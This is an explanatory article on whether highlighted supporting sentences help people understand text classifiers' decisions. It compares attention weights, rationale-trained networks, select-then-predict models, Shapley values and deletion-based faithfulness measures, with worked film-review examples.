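# Do selected supporting sentences help people understand a model's decision?

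## What is a selected-sentence explanation, and what would count as helping?

A text classifier is a program that assigns a document one label from a fixed set, such as spam or not spam for an email, or favourable or unfavourable for a review. Most classifiers also produce a score, commonly a number between 0 and 1, for the estimated probability of the label. Neither the label nor the score gives a reason for the decision. A selected-sentence explanation tries to give one by showing one or more whole sentences from the document, usually the few that the classifier weighted most heavily.

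Film reviews are common test material for such explanations, because almost anyone can judge whether a critic liked a film. Strout, Zhang and Mooney (2019), in *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?*, trained classifiers on 1,800 reviews and printed the three top-weighted sentences for an unfavourable review of a comedy. With a made-up score added, a reader would see something like this:

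- Label: negative
- Score: 0.94
- First sentence: "the comic setups are obvious and the payoffs nearly all fall flat"
- Second sentence: anyone who watches the film sober will see "how truly awful it is"
- Third sentence: the film should have stuck to the "rebel" tone it tries to claim

The average review in that collection had 32 sentences, so the reader gets about a tenth of the text. The classifier was a convolutional neural network, an older design that detects short, informative sequences of words, and it labelled 90% of the test reviews correctly. Researchers have since adapted input-scoring methods for use with large language models (Sun, 2026, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*).

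Strout and colleagues also trained a second version of this classifier that differed only in how it learned to weight sentences. It gave the same review the same correct label, but two of its three top sentences mostly recounted the plot (in one, three friends deal drugs to raise money). Only the "truly awful" sentence appeared in both displays. Someone who saw the second display would get a different idea of what drove the decision.

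### Basic terms

A *rationale* is a part of the text that a person or a model has marked as support for a label. If an annotator justifies the label "negative" by underlining "truly awful", those two words are the rationale. A *highlight* is the visual marking, such as a yellow background behind the words. Many writers use the terms interchangeably, as Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) note in their survey *Human-annotated rationales and explainable text classification*.

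An *attribution* is a number that estimates how much a part of the input contributed to the model's score. For a text of n words, Sun writes the attributions as a list, a = (a₁, …, aₙ), where aᵢ estimates the importance of word i. If the parts are sentences, a 32-sentence review gets 32 numbers, perhaps 0.21 for the sentence about the payoffs and 0.01 for one that names the director. *Attention weights*, the learned weights a network uses to combine the parts of its input, are a common source of attributions. Strout and colleagues trained networks that represent a review as a weighted sum of its sentences, and the weights determine which three sentences the reader sees.

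Converting numerical weights into highlights loses information. A cut-off at three hides the fourth sentence even if its weight was nearly as large as the third's. Human annotators marked about eight supporting sentences per review in the same collection, so three sentences can be a fair sample of the evidence for a label while leaving out much of it.

Rationales also differ in size, or granularity. Herrewijnen and colleagues distinguish single words ("awful"), phrases of several consecutive words ("nearly all fall flat"), sentences and paragraphs. Smaller pieces locate the evidence more exactly, but they can lose context. For example, a highlight on "great" misleads if the sentence calls the film "not a great movie". *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven datasets with human rationales, uses phrase-like spans for film reviews and whole sentences for most of the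 other datasets. All of these rationales are copied from the input, whereas a *free-text explanation* gives a reason in new sentences, such as "The reviewer found the jokes predictable."

*Faithfulness* is how far an explanation reflects what the model actually relied on. *Plausibility* is how convincing the explanation looks to a person, whatever the model did. Suppose a classifier labelled the comedy review negative because it mentions an actor whose films critics usually dislike. Highlighting "truly awful" would be plausible but unfaithful, while highlighting the actor's name would be faithful but unconvincing to most readers. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) makes explicit that plausibility does not depend on whether the model was correct or whether the explanation is faithful.

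Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn against confusing an explanation's plausibility (how convincing people find it) with its faithfulness (how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning). Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and a persuasive reason that played no part in the prediction. They also treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because an explanation simpler than the model must leave something out. Researchers usually estimate faithfulness by deleting text. *Sufficiency* is whether the selected text alone yields the model's original decision, and *comprehensiveness* is how far the model's score falls without the selected text.

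Sun uses the term "utility" for whether an explanation helps a person reach a concrete goal, which is distinct from whether it is faithful or plausible. A claim that an explanation helps therefore needs to specify the goal.

### What a reader may want from the sentences

A person looking at three highlighted sentences may want to know why the model made its decision, or whether the decision is right, which depends on the review as much as on the model. Someone with four hundred reviews to sort by evening may only want to decide faster.

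Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, define the first two wishes precisely. Let f be the function that assigns each document its true label, and g the model, which assigns each document a predicted label. Let z(X) be whether the model errs on a document X, that is, whether f(X) ≠ g(X). Knowing why the model decided requires understanding g, and knowing whether it is right requires understanding z. In 32 papers with user studies, they could relate every behavioural measure of understanding to f, g or z. When there are only two labels and the reader can see the model's prediction, knowing z is the same as knowing f. For example, if the model labels a review "negative" and is wrong, the review is positive.

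Explanation methods mostly derive their output from g. Chen and colleagues argue that unless the reader brings some knowledge of the task, such an explanation can improve the reader's grasp of g but not of f or z. Sentences about jokes falling flat help a person check the label "negative" only because that person already knows that jokes should be funny. In authorship attribution (deciding who wrote a text), the useful evidence may be how often the writer uses small grammatical words, so three highlighted sentences would give most people nothing to check, however faithful the highlights were.

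Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) point out in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* that people at a hospital bedside must understand an explanation quickly, while a scientist may be willing to spend hours on one. Reading three sentences takes less time than reading 32, but the saved time is a gain only if the reader's decisions stay about as accurate. A study that times its participants therefore has to score their answers as well.

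### Five measures of help

The simplest measure is preference. In a test that Doshi-Velez and Kim call binary forced choice, people see two explanations and pick the better one. Strout and colleagues showed crowd workers two copies of a review with its label, each with a different set of three highlighted sentences. The workers picked the copy whose sentences better supported the label, or answered "equal". A win shows that people think one set of sentences supports the label better than the other. It doesn't show whether the model used those sentences, or whether they would make a reader doubt a wrong label. Workers in this study never saw a wrong label, because Strout and colleagues showed them only the 166 reviews, out of 200, that both classifiers had labelled correctly.

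*Simulation* means predicting the model's output, either on an input as it stands (forward simulation) or on a changed version of it (counterfactual simulation). A simulation test needs careful design, because three scathing sentences give away the answer "negative" even to someone who has learned nothing about the model. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, avoided this problem in their forward test by explaining some inputs and testing people on others. Participants studied 16 examples with the model's predictions, then predicted its output on new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the model's output on the new inputs again. The change in accuracy between the two rounds measures what the explanations added. Hase and Bansal also balanced the inputs between the model's correct and incorrect predictions, so that guessing the true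 label would do no better than chance.

A gain in such a test is good evidence that people have learned something about how the model behaves. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) also counts it, with caveats, as evidence of faithfulness. A gain does not show that people can tell when the model is wrong about a document whose true label they don't know. The result also depends on what people think an explanation implies. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), which studies language models' free-text explanations, annotators read that a monkey would not outlive a human because of their average lifespans. They disagreed about whether this settled how the model would answer a question about turtles and sharks. The paper therefore scores only the cases in which the explanation logically entails an answer. A highlighted sentence contains no stated rule, which probably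 leaves even more room for disagreement.

In *verification*, a person sees the model's decision and judges whether it is correct. The explanation helps if people who see it accept correct decisions and reject wrong ones more reliably than people who see the decision alone. Results for correct and wrong decisions need to be counted separately, because if the model is right 90% of the time, a person who accepts everything scores 90% while accepting every wrong decision. Accepting a wrong decision is called *overreliance*.

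Of the five measures, this one is closest to what a working user needs, but even a clear success would not show that the explanation was faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that colours random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because the nonsensical explanations would lead them to distrust the model's wrong answers, even though the colours had nothing to do with how the model reached its output.

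A fourth measure is how accurately readers label the document themselves. In one version, they see only the selected text. In *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?* (2022), for example, crowd workers read parts of a film review, guessed whether the whole review was positive or negative, and rated their confidence. High accuracy shows that the selected text contains enough information for a person to reach the right label, but a good summary by someone who had never seen the classifier would pass the same test. Herrewijnen and colleagues add that such scores are hard to interpret alone and suggest running the same test on rationales that people have marked. In the other version, readers see the full document, the model's label and the explanation before giving a final answer, which amounts to verifying the model's label when there are only two possible labels.

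Finally, researchers can ask people how well they understand the model. A high rating shows that people feel informed, which may affect whether they use the system, but it is weak evidence that they understand the model. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) warn of this in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, and Hase and Bansal found no sign that their participants' ratings predicted success at counterfactual simulation.

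### A case in which the measures disagree

Take an invented classifier that labels a review negative whenever the word "sequel" occurs in it, and positive otherwise. It receives ten reviews of sequels, eight hostile and two friendly, and labels all ten negative. Display A contains the three harshest sentences of each review (the friendly reviews have a few complaints in them too). Display B contains three sentences with the word "sequel", none of which expresses an opinion. If people respond sensibly to what they see, the results might look like this:

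| Measure | Display A: harshest sentences | Display B: sentences with "sequel" |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews for which people prefer the display as support for the label | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| True labels that people guess from the three sentences alone | 8 of 10 | about 5 of 10 |
| Model outputs that people predict once someone deletes the word "sequel" | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Wrong labels that people catch | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

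People with display A expect a hostile review to stay negative after the deletion, but the label changes to positive. They also accept the label on the two friendly reviews because the complaints they see fit it. People with display B find no support for the label in the sentences, so they turn to the full review and notice the two mistakes, which takes them longer. A researcher who ran only the first two tests would recommend display A.

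### Value as improvement in a decision

In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) propose defining the decision first. The researcher states what the person can do, which fact is uncertain and how much each outcome is worth. The value of an explanation is then the expected improvement in the outcome. In their example, a doctor must decide whether to order a biopsy. A biopsy that finds disease is worth 1, a needless one is worth 0, and no biopsy is worth a fixed amount ε in between. The doctor should therefore order the biopsy whenever the probability of disease exceeds ε. If ε is 0.5, an explanation that moves her estimate from 0.6 to 0.9 is worth nothing for this decision, even if she feels she has learned a lot, because she should order the biopsy either way. The framework has three quantities: the most that an ideal reasoner could gain from the facts of the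 case over knowing only the base rate, the part of that gain that people miss when they decide unaided, and the actual difference in people's results with and without the explanation. Guo and colleagues also prove that an ideal reasoner who already has the input and the model's prediction gains nothing from an explanation computed from those two. This applies to selected sentences, which are all already in the review. They can help only readers who would otherwise miss something, misjudge it or run out of time. Wanting to know why a model decides as it does can also fit this framework if the answer informs a specific choice. One of the paper's test cases is an audit of whether the developers trained a model on toxic comments.

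## How are the sentences chosen?

Strout and colleagues compared two film-review classifiers whose lists of top three sentences had nothing in common for 33.5% of the test reviews and matched completely for only 1.2%. The meaning of a highlighted sentence depends on the rule that picked it. Some rules are part of the classifier, so the numbers that determine the highlights also help determine the label. Others test a finished classifier from outside, usually by running it again on parts of the document.

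### Attention over sentences

Both of those classifiers follow designs in *Rationale-Augmented Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification*, by Zhang, Marshall and Wallace (2016). The simpler one uses attention, and it processes a film review as follows:

1. A program splits the review into sentences and replaces each word with a list of 300 numbers, its embedding. Words that occur in similar contexts have similar embeddings.
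2. Small pattern detectors, or filters, slide over every run of three, four or five words. Each filter produces one number per position, and the network keeps the largest. With 20 filters of each width, sentence j becomes a vector xⱼ of 60 numbers.
3. The network computes uⱼ = tanh(Wxⱼ + b) and compares the result with a vector c, which works roughly like a template for an important sentence. The attention weight of sentence j is αⱼ = exp(c·uⱼ) / Σₖ exp(c·uₖ). Training sets the values of W, b and c.
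4. The weighted sum d = Σⱼ αⱼxⱼ represents the whole review.
5. A final layer multiplies d by one weight vector per label and converts the results into probabilities.

The attention weights are all positive and add up to 1, so an average sentence in a 32-sentence review gets about 0.03. Training uses only the labels of whole reviews, with no labels for which sentences matter, and adjusts the weights to bring the predicted labels closer to the true ones. Strout and colleagues then displayed the three sentences with the largest attention weights αⱼ.

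This display shows only one of the two factors that determine a sentence's contribution to a label's score. Because d is a sum, the label's raw score (before conversion to probabilities) is also a sum, with one term αⱼ(w·xⱼ) for each sentence, where w is the label's weight vector. The first factor, αⱼ, is the attention weight, and the second, w·xⱼ, is how strongly the sentence's content supports the label. Suppose one sentence has an attention weight of 0.3 and a second factor of −1, while another has an attention weight of 0.2 and a second factor of 4. The first sentence lowers the label's raw score by 0.3 and the second raises it by 0.8, but ranking by attention puts the first sentence above the second.

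### Weights learned from human rationales

The rationale-augmented network replaces step 3, and its training data include human rationales. For the film reviews, these rationales were shorter than a sentence, so Zhang and colleagues used the whole sentence containing each one.

A small classifier inside the network first sorts sentences into three classes: positive rationale, negative rationale and neutral. For sentence j it outputs the probabilities p_pos and p_neg, and the larger one becomes the sentence's weight:

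d = Σⱼ xⱼ · max(p_pos,ⱼ, p_neg,ⱼ)

A sentence's weight is the estimated probability that a person would mark it as a reason for one label or the other. Unlike attention weights, these weights don't have to add up to 1, so ten strongly supporting sentences can each get 0.9.

The network first learns to recognise rationales. Nearly all sentences are neutral, so before each training pass Zhang and colleagues discarded enough of them to make the three classes equally common. The network then learns to label whole documents. It starts from the embeddings and filters it has already learned and keeps adjusting them, but the final layer of the sentence classifier stays fixed.

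The extra supervision made the classifier more accurate. On film reviews, the rationale-augmented network labelled 90.4% correctly, against 86.7% for the attention network. It also did better on four collections of medical articles, where each task was to judge whether a clinical trial had a particular weakness. One such weakness was that the people who measured the outcomes knew which treatment each patient had received, and on that task the rationale-augmented network was 69.7% accurate, against 63.3% for the attention network. These articles have about 300 sentences each, and annotators had marked far fewer than one per article on average, so a network without the extra supervision gets little help in finding the relevant sentence. However, somebody has to annotate sentences for every new task.

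Zhang and colleagues describe two ways to choose which sentences to display. One shows the sentences with the highest probability of supporting the predicted label, and the other ranks sentences by the larger of p_pos and p_neg. These methods can select different sentences when a document contains evidence on both sides. For example, if a favourable review includes one scathing remark about the soundtrack, with a p_neg of 0.95, the second method could rank that remark first while the first method leaves it out.

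### Selecting first and predicting afterwards

Under both kinds of weighting, sentences that the reader never sees still enter the document vector. A stricter design selects part of the text and hides the rest from the component that makes the prediction. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained two networks together to do this. The generator reads the whole text and makes a yes-or-no choice zₜ for each word t. The encoder receives only the selected words and predicts the output, such as the number of stars a reviewer gave a beer for its appearance.

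Training minimises a cost with three parts:

cost = ‖enc(z, x) − y‖² + λ₁ Σₜ zₜ + λ₂ Σₜ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|

The training loss has three parts: the prediction error, a penalty of λ₁ for every selected word, and a penalty of λ₂ for every switch between selected and unselected text. Six consecutive words in the middle of a review add 6λ₁ + 2λ₂ to the loss, while six scattered words add 6λ₁ + 12λ₂, so the generator learns to select phrases. Training uses no human-marked rationales. The generator samples selections, and training makes those with lower loss more probable. For appearance ratings, it selected 14% of the words, and 96% of those came from sentences that annotators had tagged as about appearance.

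Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction*, applied the idea to whole sentences, using BERT, a language model from 2018. Their selector gives each sentence a probability of being kept, and the predictor sees only the kept sentences. Instead of penalising the selector for each word it keeps, they set a target share π and penalise it during training for moving away from that target. If annotators typically mark 10% of a text, π is 0.1. After training, the model displays the share π of sentences with the highest probabilities. Hiding the rest of the text made predictions less accurate. On film reviews, the model's F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases against false alarms) was 84.0, compared with 91.0 for a model that read everything.

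An even stricter method bases the decision on a single sentence. In *Why do you think that?*, Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych (2020) ran BERT separately on each sentence, then used the sentence with the most confident prediction as the explanation and its predicted label as the decision. During training, they multiplied each sentence's error by a weight based on the prediction's confidence. The weights added up to 1, so the model could give uninformative sentences little weight only by making relatively confident predictions on others.

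Forcing the decision through one sentence worked for checking factual claims against Wikipedia, with 90.1% accuracy against 90.2% for an ordinary BERT classifier. On film reviews, accuracy fell to 60.6%, against 90.1% for ordinary BERT. Glockner and colleagues attribute this mainly to reviews weighing good points against bad ones, so that the same review contains strong evidence for both labels. Training on human rationales as well raised accuracy to 85.8%. The method therefore suits questions that one sentence can settle, and without human guidance, one sentence often can't settle whether a mixed film review is positive or negative.

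Select-then-predict models guarantee that the predictor used nothing beyond the displayed sentences, but they don't show why the selector chose those sentences. Glockner and colleagues also point out that parts of a selected sentence may be irrelevant to the model.

### Shapley values over sentences

The remaining methods can explain an already trained classifier. SHAP, one of the most widely used, is based on the game theory problem of how to divide a payoff fairly among players who produced it together. In SHAP, the players are pieces of text and the payoff is the model's score. If we add the sentences of a review to an empty page one at a time, in random order, we can measure how much each one changes the score. A sentence's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders. The values of all the sentences, plus the score of the empty page, add up to the score of the full review.

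*More Than Words* (Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) describes two ways to score sentences. The direct way drops whole sentences. The indirect way calculates a value for each word and adds up the values within each sentence. Both methods drop text by replacing its words with a special token that stands for an unknown word.

An exact calculation requires the score of every subset of the pieces. A review with 32 sentences has about 4.3 billion subsets of sentences, and a review with several hundred words has far more subsets of words. SHAP therefore runs the model on a sample of subsets and fits the values φ so that φ₀, the score of the empty page, plus the values of the included pieces matches the observed scores as closely as possible. With fewer pieces, the same number of model runs can give a more accurate estimate, which is one argument for the direct method. For their user study, Zafar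 and colleagues highlighted sentences in descending order of value until they had covered 10% of the text.

### Classifying each sentence alone

A cheaper approach treats every sentence as if it were a complete document. Qu, Arguello and Wang (2021), in *A Study of Explainability Features to Scrutinize Faceted Filtering Results*, used it to explain why a search system had assigned a film to a genre. They trained 16 logistic regression classifiers, one per genre, on plot summaries of 5 to 40 sentences. These are simple models that add up a weight for each word and ignore word order. For each sentence of a summary, they ran the genre's classifier on that sentence alone, obtained a probability P, and converted it into a highlight strength:

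strength = max(0, P − 0.5) / 0.5

A probability of 0.5 or less gives a strength of 0, and a probability of 1 gives a strength of 1. The interface sorted the strengths into five levels of colour. The lowest level, "not influential", covered strengths up to 0.20, so a sentence needed a probability above 0.6 to count as influential. The number of highlights isn't fixed, so one summary might have eight coloured sentences and another none.

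The rule can miss evidence that is spread across several sentences. In a logistic regression on word counts, each sentence adds some amount to a total, which starts from a fixed value that is usually below zero for an uncommon genre. Suppose the total starts at −2 and each of five sentences adds 1. The whole summary has a total of 3, or a probability of 0.95, but each sentence alone has a total of −1, or a probability of 0.27. The system would therefore assign the genre with high confidence and highlight nothing.

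More complex classifiers may also give erratic output for a single short sentence, because they learned from full documents. Logistic regression probably has less of this problem, since it treats a word the same way wherever it occurs.

### Quotations, removals and masks in recent work

The simplest way to get supporting sentences from a language model is to ask for them in the prompt. The prompt contains the document, perhaps with numbered sentences, and an instruction to give a label and quote the sentences that support it. A program can check that the quotations occur in the document. But the model generates the quotations the same way as the rest of its answer, and nothing in this procedure measures how the label depends on the text. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that connects the quotations to this dependence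 by rewarding a model for citations that pass tests in which researchers remove parts of the context.

Measuring the dependence directly means removing text and running the model again. The basic version is leave-one-out. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) gives the formula for a language model:

sᵢ = log p(Y | C, X) − log p(Y | C without cᵢ, X)

For a review classifier, C is the review, cᵢ is one of its sentences, X is the instruction and Y is the answer "negative". The score is positive if removing cᵢ makes that answer less probable. A 32-sentence review requires 33 runs, one with the full text and one with each sentence removed.

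That is manageable for a review but not for a prompt with tens of thousands of pieces. Liaw and colleagues found a way to estimate all the leave-one-out scores at once. They gradually turn down a piece's influence instead of deleting it, which makes the model's output a smooth function that they can approximate by a series. Backpropagation, which training also uses to compute gradients, gives the first-order terms exactly. They estimate the higher-order terms from random combinations of pieces, then remove the few pieces with the least certain estimates one at a time to get their exact scores. For an error of about ε, the number of runs needed is proportional to √log(1/ε)/ε, however long the prompt is. This guarantee assumes that the higher-order terms shrink quickly. The experiments supported this assumption for Llama-3.2-1B, a small model, but how well it holds for the largest models is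 not yet known.

Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, propose a score for prompts that contain repeated information. It measures how much information each piece of the prompt adds about the model's output when all the other pieces are already known, divided by the total for all pieces. In their example, a person asks the way to a café. One passer-by says to turn left, a second repeats the advice, and a third says to turn right. They argue that an explanation of the left turn should credit the first passer-by and give the second almost nothing. But under their formula, two exact duplicates both score zero, because each is redundant once the other is known.

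A different approach searches for the best selection as a whole. Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, give every word a mask value between 0 and 1. A value near 1 keeps the word, and a value near 0 replaces it with padding, the filler that models learn to ignore. An optimiser then adjusts all the values together to meet four aims:

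- The model should still assign a high score to the label when it reads the kept words.
- It should assign a low score to the label when it reads only the masked words.
- The kept part should be small.
- Neighbouring words should have similar values, so that the result consists of passages and not scattered words.

The second aim made a considerable difference. In a test with BERT on film reviews, deleting the selected words lowered the model's score by an average of 0.52. When Brinner and Zarrieß left out the second aim, the score fell by only 0.30, because the optimiser could stop once it had found a small set of words that was enough. The method selects passages of any length, so displaying whole sentences would require another rule, such as averaging the values within each sentence. It is also slow, taking two to three minutes per text.

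### One review, several answers

A very short review shows how far these methods can diverge. It has three sentences:

- A: "This is a dreadful film."
- B: "It is not worth seeing."
- C: "Three friends sell drugs to raise money."

Suppose a classifier gives the full review a score of 0.9 for "negative". It gives the same score to any part of the review that includes sentence A or sentence B. If both are removed, the score is 0.2, whether or not C remains.

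Leave-one-out compares the score for the full review with the score after one sentence is removed. Without A, the score is still 0.9 because B is there, so A's importance is 0.9 − 0.9 = 0. B and C also get 0, so no sentence matters according to this method, even though the score drops sharply if A and B are both removed.

A sentence's Shapley value is the average change in score from adding it, taken over the six possible orders of adding A, B and C to an empty page. In three of them (ABC, ACB and CAB), A comes before B and raises the score from 0.2 to 0.9, a gain of 0.7. In the other three, B has already raised the score, so A adds nothing. The average for A is 0.35, and by symmetry B also gets 0.35. C never changes the score, so it gets 0. Together with the empty page's 0.2, the values add up to the score with all three sentences, 0.2 + 0.35 + 0.35 + 0 = 0.9.

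The sentence-alone rule gives A and B a strength of (0.9 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.8 each. C scores 0.2, which is below 0.5, so it gets 0.

These calculations are all correct. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) sorts such methods by three decisions: how to remove text, which model output to observe, and how to summarise the results for many subsets as one number per piece of text. The methods in the example differ only in the third decision, which is why their results disagree. Leave-one-out measures how much the output changes when a sentence is removed from the full text. The sentence-alone rule uses the classifier's output for that sentence by itself. Shapley values average the effect of adding the sentence to different subsets of the other sentences, from none of them to all of them.

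Real documents contain this kind of redundancy. In an example from Glockner and colleagues, the classifier has to check the claim that Joan Crawford had four marriages. One sentence of the article says that she married four times, and the next describes how the first three marriages and the last one ended, so either sentence is enough. In another of their examples, about what people see as lightning, the reader has to combine a sentence saying that electrons are discharged with one saying that this is what we see as lightning.

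Suppose now that A and B work like the lightning sentences, so that the classifier gives 0.9 only if both are present and 0.2 otherwise. The results for A and B change as follows, while C gets nothing in either case:

| Method | Either A or B is enough | A and B are both needed |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 each | 0.7 each |
| Sentence alone, with the display rule | 0.8 each | 0 each |
| Shapley value | 0.35 each | 0.35 each |
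| Smallest set of sentences that scores 0.9 | A or B, but not both | A and B |

Leave-one-out misses the important sentences when either one is enough for the label, and the sentence-alone rule misses them when the label depends on having both. Shapley values find them in both situations, but the values are the same, so a reader cannot tell from them which situation applies. A reader needs to know this to predict the effect of an edit, because deleting one of the sentences changes the label only if it depends on both.

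A select-then-predict model tends towards the smallest sufficient set when it is penalised for each extra sentence. In the first situation A and B are equally good, so which one it selects may depend on random variation in training. The mask method of Brinner and Zarrieß would tend to keep both, because if B were left among the masked words, the classifier could still recognise the review as negative from the part that is supposed to contain no evidence. A language model that has to quote its support might give A, B or both, probably depending in part on whether the instruction asks for "the best sentence" or "all relevant sentences".

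The scores in the example do not determine which sentences a network with built-in weights would select. Two attention networks could produce exactly these scores with different values of αⱼ, since a sentence with a lower weight can have a vector that points more strongly towards the label. The rationale-augmented network would probably give both A and B high weights, because a person would probably mark both.

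The zeros from leave-one-out can also lead to a wrong diagnosis. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* extends the method to separate answers that rest on the prompt from answers that rest on what the model learned in training. The extended method converts the positive scores into shares of their total and counts a piece as real support only if its share is at least average. If no score is positive, it attributes every piece to the model's prior knowledge. For A, B and C in the first situation, this rule would imply that the classifier had not needed the review, even though an empty page scores only 0.2.

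Even Shapley values depend on details that a display doesn't show. The figure of 0.35 depends on the classifier giving an empty page a score of 0.2. A classifier with no evidence could reasonably give it 0.5 instead. If it did, and its other scores stayed the same, A and B would get 0.25 each. The plot summary would get −0.1, because adding it to an empty page would now lower the score.

The scores also depend on whether SHAP drops sentences or words. Suppose that in A the classifier reacts to the single word "dreadful", while in B it needs both "not" and "worth". If SHAP drops whole sentences (the direct method), A and B still get 0.35 each. If it drops words and adds up their values within each sentence (the indirect method), A gets 0.47 and B gets 0.23, because in a random order "dreadful" comes before the pair is complete two times out of three. A display with room for one sentence could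 then show either under the direct method, but would show A under the indirect one.

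## Do the chosen sentences show what the model relied on?

To find out whether a highlighted sentence affected the label, researchers change the text, run the model again and compare the scores. DeYoung and colleagues define two measures of this kind for their ERASER benchmark. Let m(x) be the model's score for its predicted label on the full text x, and let r be the selected part:

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

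comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

Despite the name, a low value for sufficiency is good, because it means the model's score is nearly the same with the selection alone as with the whole text. For comprehensiveness, a high value is good.

In the earlier three-sentence review, A calls the film dreadful, B says it is not worth seeing and C describes the plot. The classifier gives 0.9 for "negative" if its input includes A, B or both, and 0.2 otherwise.

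| Selection | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 |
| A and B | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 | 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 |
| C | 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 |
| A, B and C | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 | 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 |

Selecting A alone does well on sufficiency but poorly on comprehensiveness, because the classifier can still predict the label from B when A is removed. If the classifier needed both sentences, selecting A alone would score 0.7 on both measures, which is bad for sufficiency and good for comprehensiveness.

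Highlighting the entire review gets the best possible result on both measures, so comparisons between methods are only fair at equal length. DeYoung and colleagues handle this by averaging over selections of the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words. They also include a random ranking. These are some of their results for classifiers built on BERT, with single words as the units:

| Ranking of words | Film reviews: sufficiency | Film reviews: comprehensiveness | Fact-checking: sufficiency | Fact-checking: comprehensiveness |
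|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.097 | 0.129 | 0.122 | 0.037 |
| Gradients | 0.112 | 0.142 | 0.136 | 0.059 |
| LIME | 0.093 | 0.187 | 0.014 | 0.212 |
| Random | 0.330 | 0.058 | 0.122 | 0.034 |

Gradients measure how quickly the model's score changes when a word's embedding changes slightly. LIME and SHAP both run the model on many altered copies of the text and fit a simple model to the results. On the fact-checking task, a random choice of words did as well on sufficiency as attention weights, so a sufficiency of 0.122 isn't necessarily good. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) argues more generally that sufficiency can rank methods, but that nobody knows what a high or low value means in absolute terms.

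In a related test, Zafar and colleagues removed pieces of text in descending order of SHAP value until BERT's label changed. On film reviews, they had to remove an average of 15% of the text when the pieces were words and 61% when they were sentences. On Wikipedia articles, the averages were 38% and 57%. Some of this gap is unavoidable because removing a sentence also removes its neutral words. Still, a display that highlights a tenth of a review probably leaves enough unhighlighted text to produce the same label.

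### The objection that deletion creates unfamiliar text

If a classifier trained on whole reviews gets a review full of gaps, its score may fall because the input is strange, even if the missing words were unimportant. Brinner and Zarrieß point out that neural networks behave unpredictably on inputs unlike their training data. Image classifiers, for example, have given very confident labels to pictures that look like random noise.

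This is a bigger problem for sufficiency than for comprehensiveness when the selection is short. With three of 32 sentences selected, the comprehensiveness test gives the model the other 29, which still read much like a review, while the sufficiency test gives it only the three.

One response is to choose a better filler, such as the padding that Brinner and Zarrieß use. This helps, although padding normally comes at the end of a text, not in the middle. Another is to compare each selection with a random one of the same length, as DeYoung and colleagues do. Both versions of the text then have gaps, so a difference between them is harder to attribute to the gaps. Removing whole sentences also helps, since the remaining text is usually grammatical.

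The most thorough reply is to retrain the classifier. In a procedure called ROAR ("remove and retrain"), researchers delete the top-ranked text from the documents, train a new classifier on what is left and measure how much worse it performs. Because the new classifier is trained on documents with gaps, the gaps themselves should not confuse it. But it may learn to use evidence that the original ignored. If the original relied on sentence A alone, the new one could rely on sentence B and do just as well, and researchers would wrongly conclude that A had not mattered to the original.

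These tests can disagree about which method is best. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) trained LEGAL-BERT, a version of BERT for legal text, to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights would find a violation. They rescaled sufficiency and comprehensiveness so that higher is better for both, with a blank document marking the bottom of the scale and 1 the top. The mask method of Brinner and Zarrieß scored 0.61 for sufficiency and 0.78 for comprehensiveness, compared with 0.25 and 0.45 for random selection. Under ROAR, however, attention weights did best.

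Namazov and colleagues suspect that the mask method depends on longer passages, while ROAR gives higher scores for finding important single words. They also did not hold the length of the selections constant in the first comparison. The mask method's high scores are partly a result of its design, because it searches for text that does well on almost exactly these two measures.

Another method in the study tries several rankings and keeps the fragments whose masking changes the model's output most. It scored 0.62 for comprehensiveness, well above random. One fragment it selected from a case about a Moscow flat was "000 . 8 . on 28", a paragraph number with scraps of the sentences around it. The classifier may rely on paragraph numbers, or masking them may change its output for reasons that have little to do with how it processes an intact case. The comprehensiveness score doesn't distinguish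 between these explanations.

### Attention weights as explanations

Attention weights avoid the deletion problem because the network computes them while making its decision. Researchers have long disputed whether they explain that decision, and two 2019 papers, by Jain and Wallace and by Wiegreffe and Pinter, are central to the dispute. DeYoung and colleagues cite both, and several other papers, for the conclusion that attention weights do not "in general" provide faithful explanations.

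They suggest this is probably because networks mix their inputs before weighting them. In BERT, the vector at the position of "dreadful" also contains information about the surrounding words, so a large weight on that vector may reflect any of them. DeYoung and colleagues also cite Pruthi and colleagues (2020), who found it easy to train networks with deceptive attention weights.

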